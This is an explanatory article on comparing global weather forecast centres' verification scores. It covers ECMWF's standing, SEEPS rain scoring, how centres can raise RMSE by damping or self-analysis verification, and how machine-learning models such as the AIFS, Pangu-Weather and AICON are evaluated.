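The comparison of ensemble rain forecasts also has a weakness. The other centres supply TIGGE with forecasts on grids of 0.25 or 0.5 degrees and may convert them in different ways. This could affect the spread of the ensembles, and so their scores, mainly in the first days, when ECMWF does worst. Part of the gap between ECMWF and the other centres may therefore come from the data rather than the forecasts.

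Reports from 2026 describe a slightly larger lead. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, write that Cycle 49r1 improved ECMWF's medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent and increased its upper-air lead. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, published in May 2026, repeats that the centre generally does not lead in forecasts of surface weather. Both describe performance before the next upgrade, Cycle 50r1, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026.

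Claims of a record need the same care as claims of a lead. Haiden and Chevallier call Cycle 49r1 the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. In a box in the same article, ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the countries that use its forecasts, calls it the largest improvement since Cycle 46r1, "several years ago". The committee does not say which score it means, so the two claims may well refer to different scores.

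### Better forecasts or easier weather

Some years are easier to forecast than others. The quickest way to check whether this explains a change in one centre's scores is to look at other centres' scores for the same period. ECMWF's scores were lower in summer 2024 than in recent summers, but scores for other centres and machine-learning models had fallen too. ECMWF's committee therefore attributed the drop to natural variability.

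A second check uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather in six days will be the same as today's. Its error measures how much the weather changed. In the year to July 2025, ECMWF's six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height had their lowest RMSE so far in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere the persistence error also fell, so calmer weather probably helped. In the northern hemisphere it rose, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

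Neither check can fully establish whether the weather was easier to predict. All centres can improve in the same year, for example because they all start using data from a new satellite, and their curves then rise together even if the weather is no easier to predict. The error of a persistence forecast measures how much the weather changes, but some large changes are easy to predict.

ECMWF therefore also scores forecasts from a frozen system, which always uses the same model version and starts from ERA5, the successor to the ERA-Interim reanalysis. If these scores rise or fall, the cause must be the weather or the observations. A reader can compare them with the scores of the operational forecasts for the same dates.

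ECMWF's errors in forecasting the positions of tropical cyclones were larger in 2024 than in 2023. In 2025, the average error three days ahead was slightly below 150 kilometres, the lowest so far. The committee used a comparison with ERA5 to attribute the poor 2024 result to natural variability, and Haiden and colleagues report that the errors relative to ERA5 had been roughly constant for several years. Without that comparison, the results would suggest that the model got worse and then much better.

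The next table shows what such a pattern looks like. The figures are invented, except that the last operational error is close to the published one:

| Season | Operational error | ERA5 error | Operational error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 km | 190 km | 20% |
| 2024 | 168 km | 210 km | 20% |
| 2025 | 148 km | 185 km | 20% |

The operational model's error changes from year to year, but its advantage over the frozen model used for ERA5 stays at 20%, so the changes between seasons come from the weather. If the ERA5 error had stayed at 210 kilometres in 2025, the advantage would have grown to 30%, and the new record would have been due to the forecasting system.

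The rain scores are harder to interpret. The skill of ECMWF's single rain forecast began to fall in 2022. Haiden and colleagues attribute this to variation between years, because the skill of the ERA5 forecasts, which use a frozen system, fell as well. They also report that the difference in skill between the two has since recovered and is approaching its highest level. The operational forecasts must therefore have lost more skill than the ERA5 forecasts, which would not have happened if the weather had affected both equally. The weather may still be the cause, since the same weather can be harder for one model than for another, but the fact that both declined does not prove it.

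Comparing ensembles with ERA5 requires an extra step because ERA5 provides only a single forecast. ECMWF turns it into a probability forecast by adding a bell curve, whose centre and width come from the errors of the previous 30 days. Measured against this reference, ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts reached their highest skill so far after the 2024 upgrade.

The ERA5 forecasts come from a frozen system, but they still improve when more observations of the kinds it already uses become available. Subtracting their score removes that part of the progress too, so the difference mostly reflects what ECMWF gained by changing its own system.

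### Breaks in the record

Even a frozen reference has to be replaced eventually. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), ERA6 will replace ERA5, and its first data should appear towards the end of 2027. In the cyclone example, if forecasts from ERA6 had an error of 165 kilometres in 2025, instead of the 185 kilometres for those from ERA5, ECMWF's advantage would drop from 20% to 10% even though the forecasts being evaluated were the same. ECMWF would have to recompute the earlier years with ERA6 to avoid a false break in the record.

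An earlier change of reanalysis caused a jump in measured skill. ECMWF regularly runs its current model for dates in the past 20 years, to measure its skill over more cases than recent forecasts provide. The starting states for these reforecasts used to come from the ERA-Interim reanalysis and later came from ERA5. In 2020–21, the reforecasts' skill at predicting temperature in the third week rose markedly, which Haiden and colleagues attribute mainly to the better starting states. This improvement did not benefit people who used the daily forecasts.

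A change in the exchange rules can affect every centre's curve in the same way at once. The parallel run that WMO planned for June to December 2011 offered a way to measure this effect. If a centre's five-day RMSE over those months had been 50 metres under the old rules and 51.5 metres under the new ones, readers would know that a 3% rise at the changeover came from the rules. They could then multiply the older scores by 1.03 to join the two series.

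This correction is only approximate because the effect may differ by season, and a trial from June to December misses late winter and spring in the northern hemisphere. The effect may also differ between centres, regions and lead times, so each curve needs its own factor. An overlap of at least a full year would be better.

The coarse common grid prevents many breaks in the record, because a change in a model's resolution does not also change the test. In June 2023, ECMWF reduced the grid spacing of its ensemble from 18 to 9 kilometres. Near the equator, the area around one point of the common 1.5° grid holds about 86 cells of the old model and 344 of the new one. Converting the forecasts to the common grid removes much of the extra detail, so the score changes mainly if the forecast of large features has improved.

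ECMWF protects some of its own series in similar ways. When it began running reforecasts more often, it kept calculating the headline score from the same number of reforecasts per week. Missing data can still distort a curve. Thépaut warned that the Canadian scores for the polar regions in 2009 lacked some dates, and that the Japanese series for the Arctic started only in 2012.

### The precipitation comparison of 2010–11

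For decades the regular exchange left out rain, which is harder to score than height or wind. Rain gauges are sparse in many regions, most places have many dry days, and a few extreme amounts can dominate an average. Rodwell and colleagues developed the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS) to score rain forecasts.

SEEPS sorts each day into dry, light rain or heavy rain. A day counts as dry if no more than 0.2 millimetres fell. The boundary between light and heavy depends on the climate of the place and month, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. It is typically between 2 and 20 millimetres. The penalty for a wrong forecast also depends on the climate. These are the penalties at a place where half of all days are dry:

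| | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

At this place, one day in three has light rain and one in six has heavy rain. A forecaster who always predicts dry weather gets an average penalty of 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 = 1. Always predicting light rain, or always heavy rain, also gives 1. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by repeating the same forecast, and anything below 1 requires some skill. A perfect forecast scores 0. Charts usually show 1 minus SEEPS, so that higher is better.

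*Intercomparison of global model precipitation forecast skill in 2010/11* (Haiden, Rodwell and colleagues, 2012) applied the score to forecasts from ECMWF, the Met Office, NCEP and the Canadian and Japanese centres. It covered June 2010 to April 2011 and used about 4,500 stations, giving less weight to those in dense networks. Forecasts were missing on some days, so it compared the models on 319 of the 334 days.

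ECMWF had the best overall score, and the Met Office generally came second. The Canadian and Japanese models were too close to separate. Two older rain scores gave the same overall ranking, although ECMWF and the Met Office were much closer on one of them.

The gaps between the models were small compared with the effect of season and place. For three-day forecasts outside the tropics, the gaps were mostly below 0.05, while each model's skill varied by about 0.2 over the year. One-day forecasts in the tropics were only about as good as five- or six-day forecasts elsewhere, because showers and thunderstorms are hard to predict. Comparing one model's winter score with another's summer score would therefore be almost useless for judging the models.

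Even a perfect model would not score 0 in this test, because a gauge measures rain at one point and a model gives an average over a grid cell. Haiden and colleagues estimated that this mismatch accounts for just under half of the error in day-one forecasts outside the tropics.

### Weaknesses that comparison exposed

The same test showed that the winning model, ECMWF's, was comparatively poor at forecasting rain over Europe on the first day. A year later, Andersson and Richardson's *Forecast performance 2012* reported that ECMWF was ahead from day two onwards but fell behind the Met Office on day one in the seasons with few showers.

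They traced this to ECMWF's model too often predicting light rain for the first day when none fell. The British and Japanese models had less of this problem. With the penalties above, predicting light rain on five dry days in every hundred adds 0.05 to the score, as much as the usual gap between models. ECMWF's developers were already working on an upgrade to fix the problem.

First-day rain forecasts are normally the best ones a centre makes, so ECMWF's score would not have looked alarming by itself. The Met Office's score showed that a better one was possible, which ECMWF could not have learned from its own scores. Because SEEPS consists of separate penalties, the developers could also see which kind of error to look for. Rodwell notes in *Developments in precipitation verification* that such short-range errors are especially useful for improving the parts of a model that represent small-scale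 processes like clouds.

It is less clear how well the repair worked. In the 2025 evaluation, 13 years later, ECMWF again led the other centres' single rain forecasts only from day two onwards. Drizzle may no longer be the cause of this relative weakness on the first day, and the other centres have improved too.

Temperature near the ground is a more successful case. In 2024 ECMWF reported that it was not leading for surface weather, especially at shorter ranges. With Cycle 49r1 that November, it began using temperature readings from weather stations in its atmospheric analysis and improved how its model represents the land surface. The CRPS of its ensemble temperature forecasts for the northern winter improved by 11% at day one and 2% at day ten. In October 2025, the advisory committee noted that the gap to the leading centres had narrowed. Cycle 50r1 then added many more station temperature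 readings, according to ECMWF's *Section 2A.1.2.1 Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*.

The timing fits the idea that comparison guided the work, but ECMWF had good reasons to improve its temperature forecasts anyway. Its users care about them, and its own verification already showed the errors.

Haiden and colleagues wrote in 2019 that comparison with other centres helps to inform improvements to ECMWF's wave model, but they gave no example of a resulting change. Cycle 49r1 revised how the wave model represents the effect of wind, to correct a known underestimate of extreme winds over the sea. ECMWF does not attribute that correction to the comparison, so the wave exchange is weaker evidence than the rain comparison that comparing scores leads to model changes.

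All these cases involve whole forecasts, which let ECMWF calculate new scores and look for the causes of errors. None of them began with the monthly upper-air scores, the oldest part of the exchange.

### Whether the exchange made forecasts better

Rodwell and colleagues write that verification scores for the large-scale flow "have helped drive impressive improvements". Matthieu Chevallier, ECMWF's head of forecast evaluation, similarly calls evaluation a key driver of its work. They are well placed to know, but they also produce the scores. Both statements are about verification in general, which each centre would do for its own forecasts even without exchanging scores.

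The growing supply of observations, above all from satellites, is one of several other explanations for the progress since the 1980s. Rodwell and colleagues tested it for ECMWF's rain forecasts three to nine days ahead, which gained about two days of lead time over the 14 years to 2008. They compared these forecasts with ERA-Interim forecasts for the same period, which used one fixed model version, and concluded that the gain came from improvements to the system and not from the larger amount of data.

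The test rules out the simpler explanation that the same system would have improved as much just by receiving more observations. Satellites may still have mattered a lot, because a fixed system can't use every new type of instrument, and the improvements to the operational system included better ways of using satellite data.

Computing power also contributed, but a finer grid brings only modest gains by itself. ECMWF runs a version of its model with a grid spacing of 4.4 kilometres, about half the usual 9. Halving the spacing takes roughly eight times as much computing, because the model needs four times as many cells and time steps half as long. In 2024, this version was 1–3% better than the usual one for most surface variables and about the same for the upper air.

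The 2010–11 rain comparison leads to a similar conclusion. ECMWF had the finest grid, at 16 kilometres, and the best scores. But the Met Office came second with a 25-kilometre grid, ahead of the Japanese agency, which used a 20-kilometre grid. The Canadian model almost matched the Japanese one with a 33-kilometre grid.

A third cause is better data assimilation, the step that combines observations with a short forecast. By 2010, four of the five centres used some form of 4D-Var, a method that fits the model to observations spread over several hours. Methods like this spread through research papers and conferences, so the narrower gaps in 2015 could mean that weaker centres had responded to their scores, or just that all the centres had adopted the same techniques.

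A proper test of whether exchanging scores improved forecasts would need comparable centres that stayed outside the exchange, and there are none with a long record. The next best approach is to compare variables. ECMWF's rain forecasts gained about 0.14 days of lead time a year from the mid-1990s, while its forecasts of 500 hPa height gained about 0.09 days a year (2.5 days in the 28 years to 2008). If exchanging scores were the main cause of progress, the height forecasts should have improved faster, because centres had exchanged height scores since the 1980s, whereas CBS's expert team agreed a draft standard for rain only in 2014.

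The two figures cover different periods and use different scores. Better forecasts of the large-scale flow also improve rain forecasts, and some centres had been comparing several models' rain forecasts with their national gauges since the mid-1990s. Even so, rain forecasts improved quickly without a routine exchange of scores, which makes it hard to argue that progress requires one.

Comparing verification scores has shown at least one centre where it was behind, and in the case of drizzle it helped to identify the fault. Nobody has measured how much of the overall gain in forecast skill came from such comparisons, and there is no good way to use the published record to separate their effect from that of better observations, computers and methods.

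## How a centre can raise its scores without better forecasts

Comparing centres by their scores is useful only if a better score means a better forecast. A centre can raise its scores without improving its forecasts by making them less extreme, scoring them against a favourable reference, dropping awkward observations or choosing which results to report. It can do most of these things unintentionally.

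### Weakening the forecast

Suppose a centre forecasts a deep trough that does occur, but puts it in the wrong place. The mistake counts twice in the RMSE, once where the centre put the trough and once where it really was. If the trough is 100 metres deep and each of the two places covers a tenth of the region, the forecast has an RMSE of 45 metres. A forecast with no trough at all has an RMSE of 32 metres, because it is wrong in one place instead of two.

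The formula that links RMSE to correlation shows how much a centre can gain in general. If the forecast and analysed anomalies have a correlation r and the same standard deviation s, and there is no mean error, the RMSE is s√[2(1 − r)]. Now the centre multiplies all its forecast anomalies by a factor k. Their standard deviation becomes ks, and the correlation stays the same:

RMSE² = k²s² + s² − 2krs² = s²[(k − r)² + 1 − r²]

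Only the term (k − r)² depends on k, and it is smallest when k equals r. The RMSE is then s√(1 − r²).

With a correlation of 0.6, the RMSE falls from 0.894s to 0.8s. The anomaly correlation stays at 0.6 because the pattern has not changed. Forecast activity, the strength of the forecast anomalies, drops to 0.6 times its realistic level.

| Correlation | RMSE at full strength | RMSE after damping | Reduction |
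|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.316s | 0.312s | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.447s | 0.436s | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.632s | 0.600s | 5.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.894s | 0.800s | 10.6% |
| 0.40 | 1.095s | 0.917s | 16.3% |

Damping improves scores slightly in the first days of a forecast and much more towards the end. At a correlation of 0.9, weakening the anomalies by only 3% lowers the RMSE by 1.3%. Geer reported that many useful changes to a forecasting system improve medium-range scores by less than 0.5%, so smoothing too slight to notice on a map can improve a centre's scores more than a real upgrade does.

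Anomaly correlation does not fully protect against this, because a centre can smooth selectively. Suppose large weather features account for 80% of the variance, and the forecast predicts them with a correlation of 0.75. Small features account for the other 20%, and the forecast places them no better than chance. The table shows what happens if the centre removes the small features, with s set to 1:

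| Forecast | RMSE | Anomaly correlation | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.894 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All anomalies multiplied by 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Small features removed | 0.775 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Removing the small features improves both scores and reduces activity by only 11%.

WMO prohibits two of the easiest ways to raise scores by smoothing forecasts. Centres may not add smoothing when they convert forecasts to the common grid. They also have to score a single model run as their deterministic forecast, so they cannot substitute an ensemble average, which is naturally smooth. Neither rule covers smoothing inside the model, and developers usually need some to keep the calculation stable.

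### Why an honest forecaster would also damp

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that tomorrow will be 10 degrees warmer than normal and a 40% chance that it will be exactly normal. A forecast of +10 has an expected squared error of 40. A forecast of +6 has an expected squared error of 24, the lowest possible. To minimise squared error, the forecaster should therefore forecast +6, even though they are sure it will not happen.

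By the same logic as the derivation above, if a centre's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the analysis, a forecast anomaly of 100 metres is followed on average by a real one of 60 metres. Reporting 60 metres is honest and minimises the expected squared error. CAWCR notes that RMSE may encourage conservative forecasting for this reason. Machine-learning models trained to minimise squared error also tend to produce smooth forecasts.

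But many users need a realistic picture of possible weather more than a small average error. Suppose a weather service issues a warning whenever the forecast wind is at least 15 m/s above normal. The full-strength model predicts 20 m/s above normal, but the damped forecast shows 12, so the service would issue no warning if it used the damped forecast. A centre could reasonably offer both versions, provided it labels them and scores the one its users receive as the deterministic forecast.

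### Activity as a check

The 2011 revision added measures of activity because RMSE and anomaly correlation can both fail to show that a forecast is damped. A damped forecast has lower activity than the analysis, and the gap usually widens with lead time.

A centre cannot easily hide the damping by adding random noise. If it multiplies its anomalies by 0.6 and then adds enough unrelated noise to restore full activity, the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the RMSE rises to 1.13s, well above the original 0.894s.

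Even so, WMO only recommends the activity measures. Making them mandatory would cost little, since centres already compute the anomalies for the anomaly correlation.

When a centre leaves out the activity measures, readers can still estimate its forecast activity from the mandatory scores if they know how active the real atmosphere was. Suppose the analysed anomalies have a standard deviation of 100 metres, the correlation is 0.6, the RMSE is 80 metres and there is no mean error. The forecast activity must then be 60 metres. An RMSE of 89.4 metres would fit an activity of either 100 or 20 metres, and readers could tell which by looking at a forecast map. The calculation is exact only for single days, so monthly averages give a rougher answer.

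ECMWF has checked this more directly, using other centres' forecast fields. Thépaut compared the activity of 500 hPa height in the polar regions and found that it differed significantly between centres. In the Arctic, the analyses were about equally active. The Canadian and French forecasts became more active with lead time, and he asked whether the other centres' forecasts were underactive.

He also noted that a recent change to the Met Office's model had increased its activity. More activity usually raises RMSE at longer lead times unless the forecast improves in other ways, so a centre interested only in RMSE would have had reason to avoid the change.

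### Scoring against one's own analysis

The common rules require each centre to compare its forecasts with its own analysis. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, write that meteorologists have long known this can underestimate forecast errors. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020), in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, give the reason as a formula:

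(measured RMSE)² = (true forecast error)² + (analysis error)² − 2 × correlation × (true forecast error) × (analysis error)

Suppose the true forecast error is 10 metres and the analysis error is 6 metres. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the measured RMSE is 11.7 metres. If their correlation is 0.5, the measured RMSE is 8.7 metres, which is lower than the true error.

The errors in a centre's forecast and analysis are related because the same model helps produce both, so they share its biases and errors left over from earlier analyses. If a centre stopped using observations altogether, its analysis would be identical to its forecast, and the forecast's RMSE against that analysis would be zero.

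This also means that a real improvement can make a centre's scores worse. When a centre adds observations in a region that had few, its analysis moves away from what the model would have predicted. Its measured errors can then rise even though its short forecasts fit the observations better.

Hotta and colleagues measured the effect at the Japan Meteorological Agency. They ran the agency's system twice with the same model and observations, but from independent starting states. They scored the forecasts from one run against each run's analyses. The forecasts were the same, so any difference in scores came from the choice of analysis.

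Forecasts scored significantly better against their own analyses for every variable and region. The advantage generally lasted up to about two days, but only about a day for 500 hPa height and 250 hPa wind, and three days or more for 850 hPa temperature and 700 hPa humidity. For one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, it was about as large as the effect of adding or removing one AMSU-A, a satellite instrument that measures temperature at different heights. The test probably understates the total effect because both runs share the model's biases.

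WMO's report of the 2012 meeting gives no results from the earlier Met Office and Japanese studies of this problem, and ECMWF's document list for participants does not include the summaries the coordination group requested. The later work by Bowler and colleagues at the Met Office and by Hotta and colleagues in Japan is therefore a more useful source than the original studies on the size of the effect.

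*Estimating analysis error statistics using the TIGGE database* (Hamill, 2013) compared a year of analyses from five centres and found very large differences, some random and others systematic, for many common fields. Thépaut reported that over the previous decade other centres' analyses had moved closer to ECMWF's in the polar regions, but that average conditions over the Antarctic still differed considerably.

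In the exchanged scores, the typical sign of this problem is that a centre leads at day one when scored against its own analysis, but not when scored against radiosondes. Readers can make this comparison because WMO requires both sets of scores. A centre that deliberately gave observations less weight would also start its forecasts from a worse analysis, so it would lose accuracy at day five, when the benefit of scoring against its own analysis has mostly gone.

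A centre could also smooth its forecast and its analysis together. If it weakened the anomalies in both by 10%, its RMSE would fall by 10%, the correlation would not change, and forecast activity would still match analysed activity. A reader can detect this only by comparing the activity of different centres' analyses, as Thépaut did. WMO's ban on extra smoothing during conversion to the grid also applies to analyses.

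### Leaving out awkward observations

Centres have to remove faulty observations, but the same step can remove correct ones that make a forecast look bad. In the surface exchange, a station needs data for at least 90% of the period, so a centre could leave out three days out of 30 and still report a score. Suppose its temperature forecasts for a station were wrong by 2 degrees on 27 days and by 6 degrees on the other three. The RMSE is 2.7 degrees over all 30 days and 2.0 without the worst three. The file would show 27 observations where other centres had 30, so a reader who compared the counts would notice.

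Okagaki (2014), in *Recent activities in surface verification at JMA*, tested how much the choice of observations affects upper-air scores. He scored the Japan Meteorological Agency's forecasts of 850 hPa temperature against the observation lists used by ECMWF, the Met Office, the Canadian centre and the agency itself. In the southern hemisphere, changing the list altered the scores at short lead times by as much as the gap between centres. In the tropics, the scores from different lists still differed at day ten of the forecast. The effect was smallest in the northern hemisphere.

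The Canadian list gave high errors in the tropics throughout the forecast because it included one unrealistic reading that the Japanese agency had screened out. The lists also differed for reasons other than screening. In one comparison for Asia, the Japanese agency had apparently never received 10–20% of the observations that ECMWF used.

Okagaki proposed that centres exchange scores for every station without screening. Users could then drop the bad stations themselves, and drop the same ones for every centre. WMO now requires station scores for surface weather and recommends them for the upper air, but it has kept the screening. For ensemble rain forecasts, centres may omit stations that fail a quality check.

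A screening test that uses no model would be fairer. *Report on a sensitivity study in surface verification at ECMWF* (Haiden, 2014) describes a trial of one on a year of temperature readings near the ground. The test compared each reading with the same station's readings 24 hours earlier and later. It rejected a reading if the temperature jumped by more than 30 degrees and fell back the next day, or dropped by more than 40 degrees and then recovered. A passing weather front rarely causes such a sudden change and reversal.

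This screening had almost no effect on the scores outside the tropics and changed the RMSE in the tropics by about 1% at most. It also barely changed the gap between the two sets of forecasts that Haiden compared. He warned that a more thorough test might find more errors and have a larger effect. Each bad reading probably mattered more in Okagaki's study because there are far fewer radiosonde stations than surface stations.

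Even when centres are compared only at stations they have in common, a centre can look better by leaving stations out. Suppose centre A does better at one station and centre B at another. If A does not report the second station, the comparison covers only the first. WMO tells centres to include as many stations as possible but lets each choose its own list. Readers should therefore check which stations are missing as well as which ones the centres share.

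### Tuning to the main scores

Centres use the exchange's scores to decide whether a new model is ready. *Objective verification of the GEM 4DVAR parallel runs* used them to evaluate an upgrade to the Canadian model in a trial from December 2004 to March 2005. It scored heights, temperatures and winds at the standard levels over the exchange's regions, against both radiosondes and each model's own analysis.

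This is a sensible way to use scores that many people already understand. But developers who keep choosing the version with the lowest RMSE can gradually make the model too smooth without meaning to. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and each of five upgrades reduces activity by 1%. The RMSE then falls by 2.2% in total, even if the model predicts the weather no better.

The upgrade in the Canadian trial also changed the method for producing the analysis. Scores against each version's own analysis therefore reflected changes in both the forecasts and the reference, so the radiosonde scores were an important second check.

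Developers can also neglect what the main scores do not cover. A change that improved forecasts of 500 hPa height but made rain forecasts slightly worse would have looked like a clear gain in the early exchange, which did not include rain. The exchange now covers more variables, which has reduced this problem, but a centre can still concentrate on the few charts people look at most.

### Leaving out optional scores

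A centre can follow the mandatory rules and still omit results that make it look bad. For example, a centre whose ensemble has a good CRPS but poorly calibrated probabilities can leave out its reliability tables. It can also withhold activity measures and humidity scores. If it sends only monthly averages, the lead centre cannot calculate confidence intervals for its scores.

Missing scores are easy to see but hard to interpret, because a small centre may lack the staff to compute them. A public monthly table of submissions would at least show whether a centre had stopped sending a score after that score got worse.

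### What proper scoring rules guarantee

Meteorologists call a score for probability forecasts proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe. If every other report gives a worse expected score, the score is strictly proper. For the Brier score, suppose the forecaster believes that rain has a probability p but reports q. The expected score is:

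p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can influence only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. The table compares this score with one that uses the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Reported chance of rain | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
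|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a probability forecast is scored by its absolute difference from the outcome, the forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. The CRPS is also strictly proper, because it adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

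Some other common measures give no such protection. CAWCR points out that a forecaster can raise the hit rate by predicting the event more often, and reduce the false alarm rate by predicting it less often. Publishing both rates lets readers see when a forecaster has done either.

Under a proper score, honest reporting gives a centre the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of finishing first. Suppose two centres both believe that the chance of rain is 70%, but one reports 70% and the other 80%. The second centre has the worse expected Brier score, 0.22 against 0.21, but it will beat the first whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. Exaggeration can therefore win a ranking based on a few cases, though over thousands of cases the exaggerating centre's average score will be clearly worse.

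The guarantee also fails, even with the CRPS, if the centre can influence the outcome used for scoring or choose the cases afterwards. A centre that scores its ensemble against its own analysis partly determines that outcome, and one that drops failed forecasts reports only part of its record.

A centre can also improve its expected CRPS by choosing where to place the members of a finite ensemble. With only two members, it does best by placing them at the 25% and 75% points of the distribution it believes in. Two random draws from that distribution would represent its uncertainty just as honestly, but would score worse on average. The advantage shrinks as the ensemble grows.

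### Gaming or drift

Deliberate gaming and gradual drift can produce the same RMSE, but users can sometimes tell them apart by scoring the forecasts they receive. If a centre smooths only the copy it scores, its published scores will be better than the users' scores. If the model itself has become too smooth, the two sets of scores will agree.

The reviews and experiments described here document no case of deliberate gaming. Richardson and Mittermaier found inconsistent procedures and some errors, and Okagaki found that using a different list of observations could change the scores considerably, but none of them accused a centre of manipulating its results. They were not looking for cheating, however, so this is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

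Two of the known errors look more like ordinary mistakes than gaming, because they worked at least partly against the centres' interests. A centre trying to raise its scores would be unlikely to have kept the unrealistic reading in the Canadian list. The plain averages in the Indian scripts would have improved RMSE but made anomaly correlation worse.

The evidence for drift is stronger but still incomplete. Mathematically, choosing models by RMSE favours smooth forecasts, and Thépaut found that activity differed between centres. But he did not show that trying to raise scores caused the differences. A model can also be underactive because its grid is coarse or it represents some physical process badly.

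### What restrains the centres

Most centres in the exchange are public bodies whose own forecasters rely on the same models, and an artificially low RMSE would not help those forecasters predict a storm. But public bodies compete for funding and prestige, so they still have a motive to look good.

Users can also check the forecasts themselves. In *Application and verification of ECMWF products 2011*, Mittermaier (2011) reports that the Met Office used ECMWF's products widely and asked its forecasters which new ones they found useful. The Japan Meteorological Agency receives forecast fields from eight other centres for reference and monitoring (JMA, 2020). A centre that submitted false scores would therefore risk being caught by competitors with the data and expertise to recalculate them.

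Using several scores together makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one score often worsens another. When the forecast is uncertain, RMSE favours predicting weaker features, but the S1 score for sea-level pressure can favour stronger ones. Suppose the pressure difference between two points will be either 5 or 15 hPa, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 hPa gives the lowest expected squared error. But on S1, where lower is better, a forecast of 10 scores 40 over the two cases combined, while a forecast of 15 scores 33.

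Reputation probably matters too. The centres share data and methods, and their scientists meet regularly in WMO's working groups. A centre caught submitting false scores would lose credibility with the people whose cooperation it needs. This deters deliberate cheating more than gradual smoothing, because developers who smooth a model slightly at each upgrade may believe they are improving it.

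## Scoring machine-learning weather models by the same rules

Since 2022, machine-learning weather models have caught up with physics-based models on many of the standard scores, and in some cases overtaken them. They learn to predict the weather from decades of past data, usually the ERA5 reanalysis, rather than by solving the equations of physics. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it can predict the next state of the atmosphere, typically six hours ahead, from the present one. For a ten-day forecast, the model runs this step 40 times, using each output as the next input.

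Training a machine-learning weather model can take weeks on many specialised chips, but the finished model is fast. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast makes a forecast in about a minute on a single chip. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, takes around 50 minutes on 64 large computing nodes. Companies and universities can therefore make global forecasts without a weather centre's supercomputer, although they still need an analysis to start from.

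### A benchmark built on WMO practice

Rasp and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, built WeatherBench 2 to make machine-learning weather models easy to compare. They closely followed the verification procedures of WMO and of centres like ECMWF. They also published the scoring code, the reference data and a set of baseline forecasts, so anyone could score a new model on the weather of 2020.

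WeatherBench 2 scores every forecast with the same program, which rules out errors like the misplaced regions in the Indian scripts. But developers may choose their own training data, resolution and starting states, so WeatherBench 2 compares whole forecasting systems. A better score does not show which part of a system made its forecasts better.

### Pangu-Weather in an operational setting

In early papers, machine-learning models started their forecasts from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues ran the first comparison under conditions close to daily operations. They started Huawei's Pangu-Weather from the same ECMWF analysis as the IFS and scored both models against that analysis on WMO's 1.5° grid.

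In the northern winter of 2022–23, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as good as that of the IFS beyond day three. But its bias grew with lead time, it predicted tropical cyclone intensity poorly, and its maps were visibly smoother. In one example, both models forecast far too mild a night for Sodankylä in northern Finland, where the temperature fell to −29°C. Pangu-Weather gave an earlier hint of the cold, but its map lacked the smaller features of the IFS map.

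The standard check for smoothing, forecast activity, did not reveal this. Pangu-Weather's activity was similar to that of the IFS because large weather features dominate the measure. Suppose large features account for 95% of the variance in a field, and a model predicts them at full strength but halves the strength of everything smaller. Its activity is then √(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.25), or 98% of the correct value, a drop that is easy to miss.

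### Where the scores stand now

ECMWF's machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has run operationally since 25 February 2025. An ensemble version with 51 members followed on 1 July. According to Haiden and Chevallier, both versions typically have medium-range errors 5–15% lower than the corresponding IFS forecasts. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, which gives users forecasts of the same quality half a day to a day earlier.

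The AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than the IFS but tends to make them too weak, so its intensity errors are generally larger. In the evaluation by Haiden and colleagues, the AIFS's upper-air skill is very similar to GraphCast's, while the IFS has moved slightly ahead of Pangu-Weather. ECMWF has since replaced the first version of the AIFS with a second, introduced alongside Cycle 50r1 of the IFS.

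Results at the German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), are more mixed. Its model AICON became fully operational on 2 March 2026 and now helps forecasters decide on weather warnings. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, compared a year of its forecasts with those of ICON, DWD's physics-based model, using weather stations and radiosondes as the reference:

| Quantity | AICON compared with ICON |
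|---|---|
| Most surface variables, first days | Better, especially in summer |
| Upper-air humidity | Somewhat better |
| Upper-air temperature and wind | Somewhat better in summer, weaker in winter |
| Surface pressure, after about day two | Worse |
| Height of pressure levels | Significantly worse, especially in winter |
| Daily rain totals, days one and two | Better at telling wet from dry |

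AICON looks clearly better when DWD scores both models against its own analysis. Göcke and colleagues point out that AICON has far fewer vertical levels than ICON, so converting its output to the levels of the balloon readings adds more error. AICON was also trained on analyses made with the ICON system, which may give it a further advantage when it is scored against DWD's analysis.

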